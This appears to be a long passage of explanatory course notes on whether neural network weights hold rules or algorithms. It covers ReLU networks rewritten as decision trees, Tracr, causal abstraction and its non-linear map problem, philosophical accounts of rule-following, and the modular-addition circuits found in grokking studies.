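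Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, used this fact to rewrite networks as trees. Each unit becomes a yes-or-no test on the input, and each branch ends in a leaf that holds a linear formula. The tests for later layers depend on the answers to earlier ones, because those answers determine what the later units receive. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every ordinary layered ReLU network has a tree with exactly the same output for every input.

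As an example, Aytekin trained a small network to approximate y = x² from 5,000 examples between −2.5 and 2.5. Its four hidden units used a variant of ReLU that multiplies negative numbers by 0.3 instead of turning them into zero. Four tests give 16 leaves, but most are impossible to reach, since no number is both below −1.16 and above 0.32. Five remain:

| Input x | Output |
|---|---|
| below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
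| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

For x = 2, the network gives 4.11, which is close to 4. For x = 0.1 it gives −0.22, although no square is negative, and for x = 10 it gives about 32 instead of 100. Aytekin points out that the boundaries are asymmetric, so the network has not learned that x and −x have the same square. It contains conditionals, but they do not amount to a method for squaring numbers.

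The tree is rarely useful for larger networks. Aytekin notes that 64 units in the first layer give 2^64 branches, about 18 quintillion. This is an upper limit, and *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) reports that real networks typically stay far below it, both before and during training. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that in untrained networks, the average number of regions along a straight line through the inputs grows only in proportion to the number of units. A network with millions of units can still have a huge number of regions along a single line.

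Each branch is also hard to read, because every test can involve all the inputs. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, a single test is a weighted sum of 784 brightness values. The network is usually a shorter description than the tree. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, showed that M units can represent a tree with 2^M leaves. Rewriting a network as a tree is still useful for small networks that control machines. According to *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023), it can greatly reduce the time needed to verify such a controller.

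A more basic weakness of the tree as evidence of logic in model files is that every ReLU network has one, even a network with random weights. The equivalence proves that the weights hold if-then rules, but these rules may have nothing to do with the task. McCulloch and Pitts were similarly cautious about their own theory. They could replace a net that learns with a fixed net that behaves identically, but wrote that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation".

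The exact rewriting also depends on ReLU having two straight pieces. Aytekin's title covers all neural networks, but a smooth curve has no straight pieces, so he treats it as having infinitely many. Even one smooth unit then needs an infinitely wide tree, which he admits "might not be a useful result". A finite tree can only approximate a network that contains a smooth function, and nearly all language models contain one called softmax.

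### Attention as a soft lookup

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token's position. Layers of units like those above process each position separately. Attention, the other main operation, moves information between positions.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) sets out the arithmetic of attention. Three sets of weights turn the numbers at each position into a query, a key and a value. The engine compares one position's query with the key of every position it may use, by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The sum is scaled to give a score for each pair. Softmax then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the resulting shares add up to 1. The output is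 the average of the values, weighted by these shares.

Suppose three positions hold the values 10, 20 and 30, and a query matches the first key with a score of 4 and the others with 0. Attention gives the values shares of about 96.5%, 1.8% and 1.8%, and returns their blend, 10.53. If the matching score rises to 10, the result is 10.001. An ordinary lookup table would return exactly 10, and larger weights can bring attention's result arbitrarily close to that.

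The engine performs the same comparison every time, and the weights determine what counts as a match. They can match a closing bracket to an opening one, or each position to the one before it. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) gives an explicit construction of a single transformer block that can apply any of the 256 possible yes-or-no rules about a cell and its two neighbours. Attention retrieves the neighbours' values, and the ReLU units apply the rule.

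### Expert routing

In all of these examples, the engine performs the same operations whatever the input. It computes an "off" unit just as it computes an "on" one, whereas an ordinary if-statement skips the branch that does not apply. The mixture-of-experts model that Santora discussed does skip some operations, because it runs only the top-scoring experts.

A minimal version has one input x and two experts. The first returns x and the second returns −x. Two routing weights, 1 and −1, give the first expert a score of x and the second a score of −x, and the system uses the expert with the higher score. For x = 3 it uses the first expert, which returns 3. For x = −3 it uses the second, which also returns 3. The system therefore returns the absolute value of x. Swapping the routing weights makes it use the other expert each time, so both answers become −3.

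The engine contains the instruction to choose the highest score, which a programmer wrote. The weights contain the condition that decides which expert runs. In a real model, training sets that condition, so the branch is partly programmed and partly learned.

### A program compiled into weights

Attention and ReLU layers together can carry out programs. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces RASP, a programming language whose instructions correspond to operations in a transformer. Elementwise instructions work on each position separately, as the ReLU layers do. For each position, "select" marks which positions to read from and "aggregate" averages the values there, as attention does. RASP also has an if-else expression, which one example uses to keep every second letter and replace the others with dashes, turning "hello" into "h-l-o". The language has no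 loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer cannot repeat its layers a variable number of times.

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns RASP programs into actual weights. Their main example calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. With simplified names, the program is:

```
is_x    = (tokens == "x")
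so_far  = select(indices, indices, <=)
share   = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
```

Tracr first works out which instructions depend on which others and what values each can produce. It then translates each instruction into a block of weights and assigns the blocks to layers in a workable order. Each position carries a list of numbers, and Tracr reserves a separate place in that list for every variable. For this program the list has 14 entries. Twelve describe the token and its position or hold constants, and the other two hold `is_x` and `share`. Finally, Tracr writes out the weight matrices.

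For the input "x a c x", the forward pass produces:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x`, from the first ReLU layer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions that attention averages | 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 4 |
| `share`, from the second attention layer | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first ReLU layer acts as a lookup table that gives 1 for x and 0 for any other letter. For the averaging, the attention weights compare position numbers and give a high score to every position up to and including the current one. Tracr multiplies these scores by 100, so at the letter c the first three positions receive almost exactly a third each and the last x receives almost nothing. The shares always add up to 1, even when no position qualifies, so Tracr puts a marker at the start of every input to receive the attention in that case.

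If someone edits the lookup table to give 1 for a instead of x, the same network returns 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, the fraction of a's. The engine stays the same. It is a standard transformer implementation without one common rescaling step, and it contains no code for counting letters. Santora's premise that the procedure is in the engine is therefore wrong for this network, although the architecture also contributes, since Tracr chooses the number and size of the layers to suit the program. Besides people and compilers, language models can also write such weights, according to Lehmann's *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026).

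### What one forward pass cannot do

A network can do some tasks without a loop even though they seem to need one. Lindner and colleagues compiled a program into a network that sorts a list of numbers with no repeats, using two attention layers. The first layer counts, for every number at once, how many others are smaller, and the second uses that count to move each number to its place.

Other tasks seem to require sequential steps. A longer text gives a transformer more positions to process in parallel, but no more layers. Kolaitis and Sengupta survey the resulting limits. With realistic numerical precision, a single forward pass can compute only what circuits in a class called TC⁰ can. These circuits consist of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, and their number of layers does not grow with the input.

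*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this limit on a task that resembles following a shuffle. Each token stands for a way of rearranging five objects, and the model has to give the result of performing all the rearrangements in order. The hardest version has 60 possible answers. The researchers trained small four-layer transformers to write down the running result after each move, and these models solved sequences of every length tested, from 8 to 128 moves. When the researchers erased the written steps, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Models trained to answer directly did well only on short sequences, and adding layers merely increased the length at which they failed.

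The theory behind this is less certain than the experiment. As of August 2026, researchers did not know whether TC⁰ circuits can do everything that ordinary programs can do in a reasonable time, though most believe they cannot. Nobody has proved that these circuits cannot do the shuffling task either.

Written steps help because a language model produces text one token at a time. After each forward pass, the engine adds the new token to the input and runs the network again, so the model can use its earlier output as working memory. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that T such steps can simulate any circuit with T gates. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine. At each step, the transformer writes a token that records the symbol on the tape and the direction of the next move. To read the tape at the machine's current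 position, it adds up all the moves so far, finds the last time the machine was there, and takes the symbol from that token. Some transformers can imitate any Turing machine if the text can be arbitrarily long, but real models have a maximum text length, just as real computers have limited memory.

The loop is in the engine, as Santora maintains. But the weights determine what each pass produces and when the model outputs the token that ends the text, so they supply the condition for stopping. Designers can also repeat the layers inside the network without producing any text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) compares this approach with written steps.

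These constructions prove that weights can hold an algorithm, but they don't prove that training will put one there. The weights for XOR and OR in the hall-light network differ in one number and give different outputs only when both switches are up. If the training examples never include that case, both sets of weights fit them perfectly. Even complete examples may not be enough, because the training procedure still has to find the right weights. *Breaking Through*, another chapter of the same course notes, says that in 1969 people could design a network for XOR by hand but had no broadly effective way to train one. Training methods have improved enormously since then, but they still sometimes fail to find weights that are known to exist. Lehmann cites a 2021 result on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. A very small network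 can run the game exactly, but networks of that size rarely learn to.

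## Stating a rule, following it and matching its results

Three door alarms could produce identical logs for a month. The first looks up rule 7 in a file and applies it. The second has no rule file and computes max(0, door − authorised) from three weights. The third is a siren on a timer, set to sound once, which happens to be when the month's only intruder opens the door. Rule 7 correctly describes all three logs, but only the first alarm contains the written rule, and the third would have sounded at the same time even if the intruder had come an hour later. A trained network that gives correct answers could resemble any of these alarms, and its answers alone may not show which one.

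### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

The philosopher Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two grammars of English, one old-fashioned and modelled on Latin and the other streamlined, that allow exactly the same sentences. The boys in one Danish school learn English from the first, those in another school learn it from the second, and they all end up speaking alike. Fitting is "a matter of true description", so both grammars fit the speech of every boy. Guiding is "a matter of cause and effect", so each grammar guides only the boys who studied it. Both grammars also fit the speech of native English speakers but guide none of them.

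Quine added that a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it. MYCIN came close to meeting this condition because it displayed the rule it was evaluating when a physician typed WHY. The three-weight alarm does not meet it, even though its siren responds to the door and the badge exactly as rule 7 describes. Conversely, a chatbot may recite the schoolbook rule for carrying digits yet add numbers by some other method.

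The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers believed in a case between fitting a rule and being guided by it, in which native speakers follow particular grammatical rules without being able to state them. On this view, one of two grammars that allow the same sentences can be right and the other wrong. Quine did not rule this out, but he asked what evidence could support it. Suppose one grammar divides a three-part sentence after the first part and the other after the second. Asking native speakers which division is real doesn't help, because linguists do not know what the question means until they have a test for it. Quine thought the evidence might come from other behaviour, such as which inferences speakers accept.

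Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that people who study neural networks have a major advantage. They can record every number in a forward pass and change any of them, but they still need to decide what to look for.

### Rules that no part of the system states

Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, told a story in the 1970s about a programmer who said that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. This was useful to know because the program did tend to play that way. But no line of its code expressed such a policy, and the habit resulted from instructions about other things.

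Dennett later called information explicit if a system stores it in a usable form, implicit if it follows logically from what the system stores, and tacit if it is built into the way the system works. If a file contains "contractors are not authorised" and "Ana is a contractor", the fact that Ana is not authorised is implicit in the file. The rules of addition are tacit in a pocket calculator, whose circuits add correctly without looking up the rules.

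An engineer can point to the circuits in the calculator that add two digits and pass on the carry, but nobody can point to the part of the chess program that brings the queen out early. A rule that someone attributes to a neural network could be like either of these.

David Kirsh argued in 1990 that information is explicit to the extent that a system can use it quickly, whether or not someone has written it down. The expression ∛125 refers to the number 5, but a system has to calculate before it can use the 5. By this standard, a value that the next layer of a network can extract with one weighted sum is more explicit than one that takes several layers to work out.

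Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, puts more weight on the observer. She treats a rule as explicit if someone with the right expertise can read it off the system, and as tacit if finding it takes a lot of interpretation. This standard can conflict with how easily the system itself can use the information. A programmer's comment in a source file is easy for a person to read but has no effect when the program runs, while a weighted sum of 784 brightness values is almost unreadable to a person but easy for a network's next layer to use. The dissertation *Rules and Representations in the Classicism-Connectionism Debate* disputes the usual view that networks lack explicit rules, and argues instead that they cannot implement a certain kind of tacit rule.

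### Why some rules have to stay unwritten

Counting only written rules would not avoid these difficulties, because no system can work by written rules alone. Lewis Carroll showed why in a short dialogue published in 1895. Achilles asks a tortoise to accept two statements: things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The tortoise accepts both but does not accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles then asks it to accept a third statement, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise accepts this too but still does not draw the conclusion. Achilles now needs a fourth statement, that if the first three are true, the conclusion must be true, and so on without end.

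The alarm's rule file has the same problem. Even when the door is open and the person is unauthorised, rule 7 does nothing until something applies it. A programmer could add a rule 8 saying that if all of a rule's conditions hold, its action should be performed, but something would then have to apply rule 8. In practice, the engine's code applies the rules, the processor runs that code, and the processor's circuits work without using any statement of what they should do.

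Every system that uses stored rules therefore also relies on some tacit ones. If a network could follow a rule only when the rule was written in its file, the circuits that run MYCIN could not follow their tacit rules either. But Carroll's regress does not show which tacit rules a particular network has, or that it has any interesting ones.

### Plus and quus

In 1982, Saul Kripke gave an example of how a person's past answers can fit more than one rule. He defined an operation called quus, which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. In the example, someone who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. All their earlier answers fit both plus and quus. A sceptic objects that they had been following quus all along and should have answered 5. Kripke, who developed the puzzle from the work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, asked what fact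 about the person proves the sceptic wrong.

A network trained on every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 56 may get all 3,249 sums right and be computing either addition or quus. Testing it on 68 + 57 could rule out quus, but not an operation that starts to differ from addition at 1,000. No finite set of tests can rule out every such alternative.

Examining a network's internal parts can narrow down which rule it follows. To compute quus, the network needs a part that detects numbers of 57 or more and overrides the sum. If researchers find no such part, and find units that handle large and small numbers in the same way, they have a reason to expect the network to answer 125 for 68 + 57.

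Kripke also considered machines, and he doubted that a machine's construction fully determines which rule it follows. Real machines break down, and calling an output a malfunction assumes that the machine was supposed to compute something else. Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a network built to judge whether two items are the same is right about every pair except one, which it wrongly judges to be the same. The network could be following the rule for sameness and making one mistake, or following a slightly odder rule perfectly.

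Their own test, applied strictly, favours the odder rule because that rule matches the network exactly. They suggest that the simple rule may still explain more, for example if a larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and corrects it. Whether an answer counts as a mistake then depends partly on facts outside the network.

### Davies's conditions for a tacit rule

In 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies proposed conditions that distinguish tacit rules from mere agreement with a rule. Budding explains these conditions with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". Its inputs include several differently worded sentences about the Eiffel Tower and several about the Brandenburg Gate.

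Davies's main condition is that the outputs for related inputs must have a common cause inside the network. If the network has a tacit rule that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, a single internal mechanism leads from all the Eiffel Tower sentences to "Paris", whereas a network that has memorised the sentences one by one has a separate path for each. Davies also requires the inputs and outputs to have meanings, and the related inputs to share some feature that activates the common mechanism.

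This gives an answer to Quine's question about evidence. Both versions of the toy network give the same answers to every sentence, but changing their internals affects them differently. Altering the common mechanism in one changes its answers to all the Eiffel Tower sentences, while altering one memorised path in the other changes only one answer.

Davies thought that typical neural networks fail his conditions. They represent a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern in "a cup of coffee", so the inputs share no feature that could trigger the same mechanism each time.

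Budding replies that this standard is too strict for language models. Their first layer turns words into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar words, and she argues that this is enough to make the model process similar inputs in similar ways. As evidence, she cites experiments in which researchers edited a fact inside a language model and found that its answers to reworded questions changed too.

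She calls this evidence preliminary and admits it is hard to confirm that two similar inputs take identical paths. Nearby inputs could still go through different mechanisms, so her argument depends mostly on the editing experiments rather than on closeness. These experiments concern single facts, such as where a tower stands. An algorithm with several steps needs a test of each step and the connections between them.

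### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a formal test of this kind. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The correct answer is yes for two squares next to two circles, and also for a square with a circle next to a star with a triangle. The correct answer is no for two squares next to a star with a triangle. Humans and chimpanzees can learn the task, but pigeons have not succeeded.

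An obvious algorithm has two intermediate steps:

- B1 is 1 if the first two objects match, and 0 if they differ.
- B2 is 1 if the last two objects match, and 0 if they differ.
- The answer is 1 (yes) if B1 and B2 are equal, and 0 (no) if they are not.

Each line is the same operation, XNOR, which gives 1 when its two inputs are equal. It is the opposite of the XOR in the hall-light example.

To test whether a network implements this algorithm, researchers first propose a map that assigns a group of the network's units to each step of the algorithm and specifies how to translate those units' values into the step's value. They then change the units' values during a forward pass and make the corresponding change in the algorithm. If the map is right, the two results agree after translation for every change the map covers.

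Researchers usually make this change with an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input and record the values of the units assigned to a step. They then run it on another input and replace those units' values with the recorded ones. This keeps each inserted value within the range the network produces by itself.

Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that passes the test. It has four inputs, two layers of four ReLU units, one output unit and no biases. Each column of numbers holds the multipliers for one unit of the next layer:

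```
 first layer         second layer        output

  1  -1   0   0       1  -1   1   0        1
 -1   1   0   0       1  -1   1   0        1
  0   0   1  -1      -1   1   0   1       -0.99
  0   0  -1   1      -1   1   0   1       -0.99
```

With x1 to x4 for the inputs, h1 to h4 for the first layer and k1 to k4 for the second, the matrices amount to these formulas:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 - x2)              h2 = ReLU(x2 - x1)
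h3 = ReLU(x3 - x4)              h4 = ReLU(x4 - x3)

k1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 - h3 - h4)    k2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 - h1 - h2)
k3 = ReLU(h1 + h2)              k4 = ReLU(h3 + h4)

y  = ReLU(k1 + k2 - 0.99*k3 - 0.99*k4)
```

Each input is 0 or 1. An output of 0 means yes, and a positive output means no. The minus signs before 0.99 are necessary because plus signs would make the output positive when both pairs differ.

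The map assigns h1 and h2 to step B1. If the first two inputs match, both units are 0. If they differ, one unit is 1 and the other is 0. So B1 is 1 when h1 and h2 are equal, and B2 depends on h3 and h4 in the same way. The second layer has no counterpart in the algorithm.

The table shows an interchange intervention on B1. The last column shows the run on 1, 1, 1, 0 with h1 and h2 replaced by their values from the run on 0, 1, 0, 0.

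| | Input 1, 1, 1, 0 | Input 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 with h1 and h2 replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 to h4 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| B1, B2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| k1 to k4 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| y | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Answer | no | no | yes |

Both ordinary runs give no, but the intervention gives yes. The algorithm gives the same result, because replacing B1 makes both pairs count as different. Replacing the units of a step also has exactly the effect the algorithm requires in the other interventions, because the second layer uses only the sums h1 + h2 and h3 + h4, which are 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a differing pair.

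Trained networks are rarely this tidy. In earlier work, Geiger and other researchers trained a network on the same task and could not find separate groups of units for B1 and B2. They could find B1 and B2 after rotating a layer's values, which means describing them along new axes. With two units, for example, neither value alone might show whether a pair matches, but their sum might. Researchers can find a suitable rotation with a training procedure called distributed alignment search. They then report how often the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts after an intervention. Researchers have used such interventions to test many circuits in trained networks.

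### Whether everything implements everything

The freedom to choose a map causes a problem that philosophers noticed long before it was applied to neural networks. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that, under a loose definition of "implement", ordinary physical objects implement every program of a simple type. Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B, once a second. A rock's exact physical condition is always changing because its atoms move. If its conditions in four successive seconds are r1, r2, r3 and r4, we can define A as "r1 or r3" and B as "r2 or r4". Under this map, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, as the program does. John Searle similarly wrote that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, since some pattern in its moving molecules has the right structure.

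David Chalmers replied in 1996 that such maps cover only what actually happened, while a program also determines what would have happened from a different state or with a different input. He required a map to cover those cases too. He also required separate parts of the object to correspond to separate parts of the program's state, with matching causal links between them. The hand-built network meets both requirements, but the rock meets neither. Many philosophers assumed that conditions like these had solved the problem.

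The problem returns, however, if a map may transform a network's values in any way. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that answers the question about the two pairs in a single step from all four inputs. The circuit also checks whether the first pair matches, but nothing uses the result. Changing that result doesn't change the answer, so the circuit fails a direct intervention on B1.

A cleverer map can still support the claim that the circuit implements the two-step algorithm. It uses the idle result as B1 and compares that result with the answer to calculate B2, which gives the correct B2 in every case. For instance, if the first pair matches and the answer is yes, the second pair must match too. But to set B1 to "match" under this map, a researcher has to fix the idle result at 1 and also replace the main calculation with one that uses only the second pair, which amounts to rewiring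 the circuit. Without a limit on the maps, the circuit still implements the algorithm under Geiger and colleagues' definition, though they acknowledge that many people will feel it does not.

### The proof and experiments by Sutter and colleagues

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general result of this kind. If there is no limit on the map, then any algorithm for a task passes the interchange test on any network that meets five assumptions:

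- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some setting of the units leads to each possible answer.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network already gives the correct answers.

The proof relies on each layer still containing all the information about the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute the value of any step of any algorithm from the layer's values. If an intervention creates a combination that the network never produces by itself, the map translates it into an unused setting of the units that happens to lead to the predicted answer. Such settings are always available because the units can take a continuous range of values and the inputs can use only a small part of it. In effect, the map carries out the algorithm using the information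 in the network's layers.

The rewriting of ReLU networks as decision trees has a similar weakness as evidence, since it too works whatever a network has learned.

Sutter and colleagues then looked for such maps in practice, comparing linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect a layer's values, with non-linear maps, which are themselves neural networks. Their small trained networks were more than 99% accurate on the task with two pairs. With linear maps, the score for the two-step algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the network uses the comparisons earlier. The score was nearly perfect in all three layers with non-linear maps, so the test no longer showed where the steps take place. The most powerful maps also scored above 80% on untrained networks with random weights, where guessing would score about 50%.

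The results for language models were more extreme. In this task, a model is told that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one intermediate step, which records whether the giver was the first or second person named. The researchers used four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two larger models learned the task, but with non-linear maps, untrained versions of all four matched the algorithm on 100% of the interventions. The trained versions of the two smaller models also matched it, though less accurately.

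The theorem does not cover these cases, because it assumes that the network gives correct answers. The map probably learned the task. The researchers trained it on a million interventions, using the algorithm's predictions as targets. Even random weights pass on enough information to distinguish the names and their order, and the map could learn which values to insert to make the network output the right name.

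The experiments did not succeed with every algorithm. One candidate for the task with two pairs, which copies the first object and then does the rest in a single step, scored around 50% with every type of map. A non-linear map could reach over 99% on its own training examples when there were only 1,000 of them, but it stayed at 55% or below with 1,280,000. The theorem guarantees that a map exists but not that anyone can find it, and the researchers concluded that their maps were probably too small for the complicated function that the proof describes.

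Another of their tasks resembles Quine's two grammars. The correct answer is "(p and q) or (q and r)", where p, q and r each state that two items match. The formula "q and (p or r)" always gives the same answer but has different intermediate steps. With linear maps, the two formulas got different scores, and the longer one's score fell towards 50% in the later layers. With non-linear maps, both scored almost perfectly, so the interventions no longer distinguished them.

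### Which maps should count

One reply is to allow only linear maps. There is some support for this in how networks work, since a layer normally begins by taking weighted sums and can immediately use whatever a weighted sum can extract. Kirsh's idea of explicitness also supports the restriction, as do the experiments to some extent. In the largest of the four Pythia models, the most powerful non-linear maps were nearly perfect at every stage of training, whereas linear maps improved roughly as the model learned to do the task and came close to perfect only at the end.

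Researchers still disagree about whether this restriction is justified. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, that store the sequence non-linearly. A linear test would miss algorithm steps stored this way, but the researchers knew of no large pretrained language model that stores them like this. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps for the mango task but say they cannot give a formal reason. They also found that a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task itself.

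A more promising reply is to test the map on new material. In the main language experiment, the training and test sentences differed but could share names. When the researchers used entirely different names in the test, they could no longer find a working map for the untrained 410-million-weight model. For the trained version, non-linear maps still scored perfectly and linear maps did fairly well. This test distinguishes a network that has learned something general from one whose map has memorised particular names. Both groups of researchers agree that generalisation matters, but there is no agreed standard for how different the new inputs must be.

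Geiger and colleagues also question whether the theorem is as damaging as it looks. Researchers can use even a strange map to control the network so that it behaves as the algorithm predicts, and Geiger and colleagues are willing to call this implementation in a minimal sense. Sutter and colleagues call causal abstraction vacuous when there are no limits on the map. The two groups disagree partly about the word "implement", since Geiger and colleagues agree that an arbitrary map may explain very little.

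They want a good explanation to predict new cases. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also manage it with arrows that point up or down. They cite similar evidence for language models from tasks such as judging whether a price lies between two others. In these tasks, intermediate steps that researchers had found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would answer correctly when the question changed in an irrelevant way, such as from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

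Researchers who claim to have found an algorithm in a trained network can guard against most of these objections. They can choose a simple type of map in advance, try the same procedure on an untrained copy of the network, and check whether the map still works on inputs unlike those used to find it.

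## Algorithms found in trained networks

One of the most thoroughly traced algorithms in a trained network performs one kind of addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, which is called addition modulo 113. A twelve-hour clock does the same with 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

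There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest, so a network that had only memorised its examples would fail most of the test. Accuracy on the training pairs quickly reached 100%, but accuracy on the test pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, and then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

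### Addition on a circle

The network's first array of weights places each number on several circles at once. The coordinates of a point on a circle are the cosine and sine of an angle, and two standard formulas give the coordinates for the sum of two angles:

```
cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) - sin(wa) × sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) × cos(wb) + cos(wa) × sin(wb)
```

On a clock face, each hour is 30 degrees. The number 10 is at 300 degrees, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87, and 3 is at 90 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine 1. The first formula gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the second gives −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, which is the position of 1.

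The network then scores every possible answer c by adding up cos(w(a + b − c)) for five values of w. Each w equals 2πk/113, where k is the number of times that the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. In the main network, training arrived at k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct answer gets the highest score. For 100 + 50, the correct answer is 150 − 113 = 37. If all five terms count equally, the scores for 37 and two wrong answers are:

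| k | c = 37 | c = 38 | c = 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The other four terms separate 37 from 45, which the network could hardly distinguish with k = 14 alone because eight steps on that circle make almost exactly one full turn.

Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves. The first array of weights had sizeable waves at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the rest of the network made significant use of five. A sum of five cosine terms explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores across all pairs and answers. Of the 512 ReLU units, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency. When the researchers replaced those units' values with the values from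 the formulas, the accuracy did not change.

They also removed frequencies from the network's output. Removing any one of the five greatly increased the error, and removing all five left the network no better than guessing. Removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70%. The main objection to causal abstraction with unlimited maps does not apply to this evidence, because simple weighted sums of the units' values are enough to recover the sines and cosines.

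The researchers repeated some of these measurements during training to follow how the algorithm developed. The network memorised answers during the first 1,400 passes. It built up the circular method over the next 8,000, with little change in test accuracy, and then lost the memorised answers. The researchers attribute this to weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The circular method needs smaller weights than a store of memorised answers, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks did not grok.

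### Clocks and pizzas

The two formulas require the network to multiply one input's cosine or sine by the other's. Attention can do this because it multiplies values by shares that depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two networks trained to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one whose attention always gave the same shares. They used the name "clock" for the method that Nanda and colleagues had described, and reported that the network with constant attention used a different method, which they called the "pizza".

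The pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. On a clock face, all pairs that add up to 1, such as 10 and 3 or 12 and 1, have midpoints on the same line through the centre. Pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on a line 15 degrees further round. The network can therefore find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to. Grouping points by their closest line divides the circle into slices. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10.

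This weakness appears in the pizza method's formula for the scores, which multiplies the clock's cos(w(a + b − c)) by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. The second factor is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the constant-attention network to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in that network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. The network's accuracy fell to zero at particular distances between the two numbers. One circle alone gave 33% accuracy, but three together gave 91% because their weak spots differ.

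Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) rejected this distinction in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded one trained network of each type that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found the same disc of midpoints in both. After comparing hundreds of circuits, they concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. The removal tests from 2023 could not tell the two methods apart, because both depend on the same frequencies in the output.

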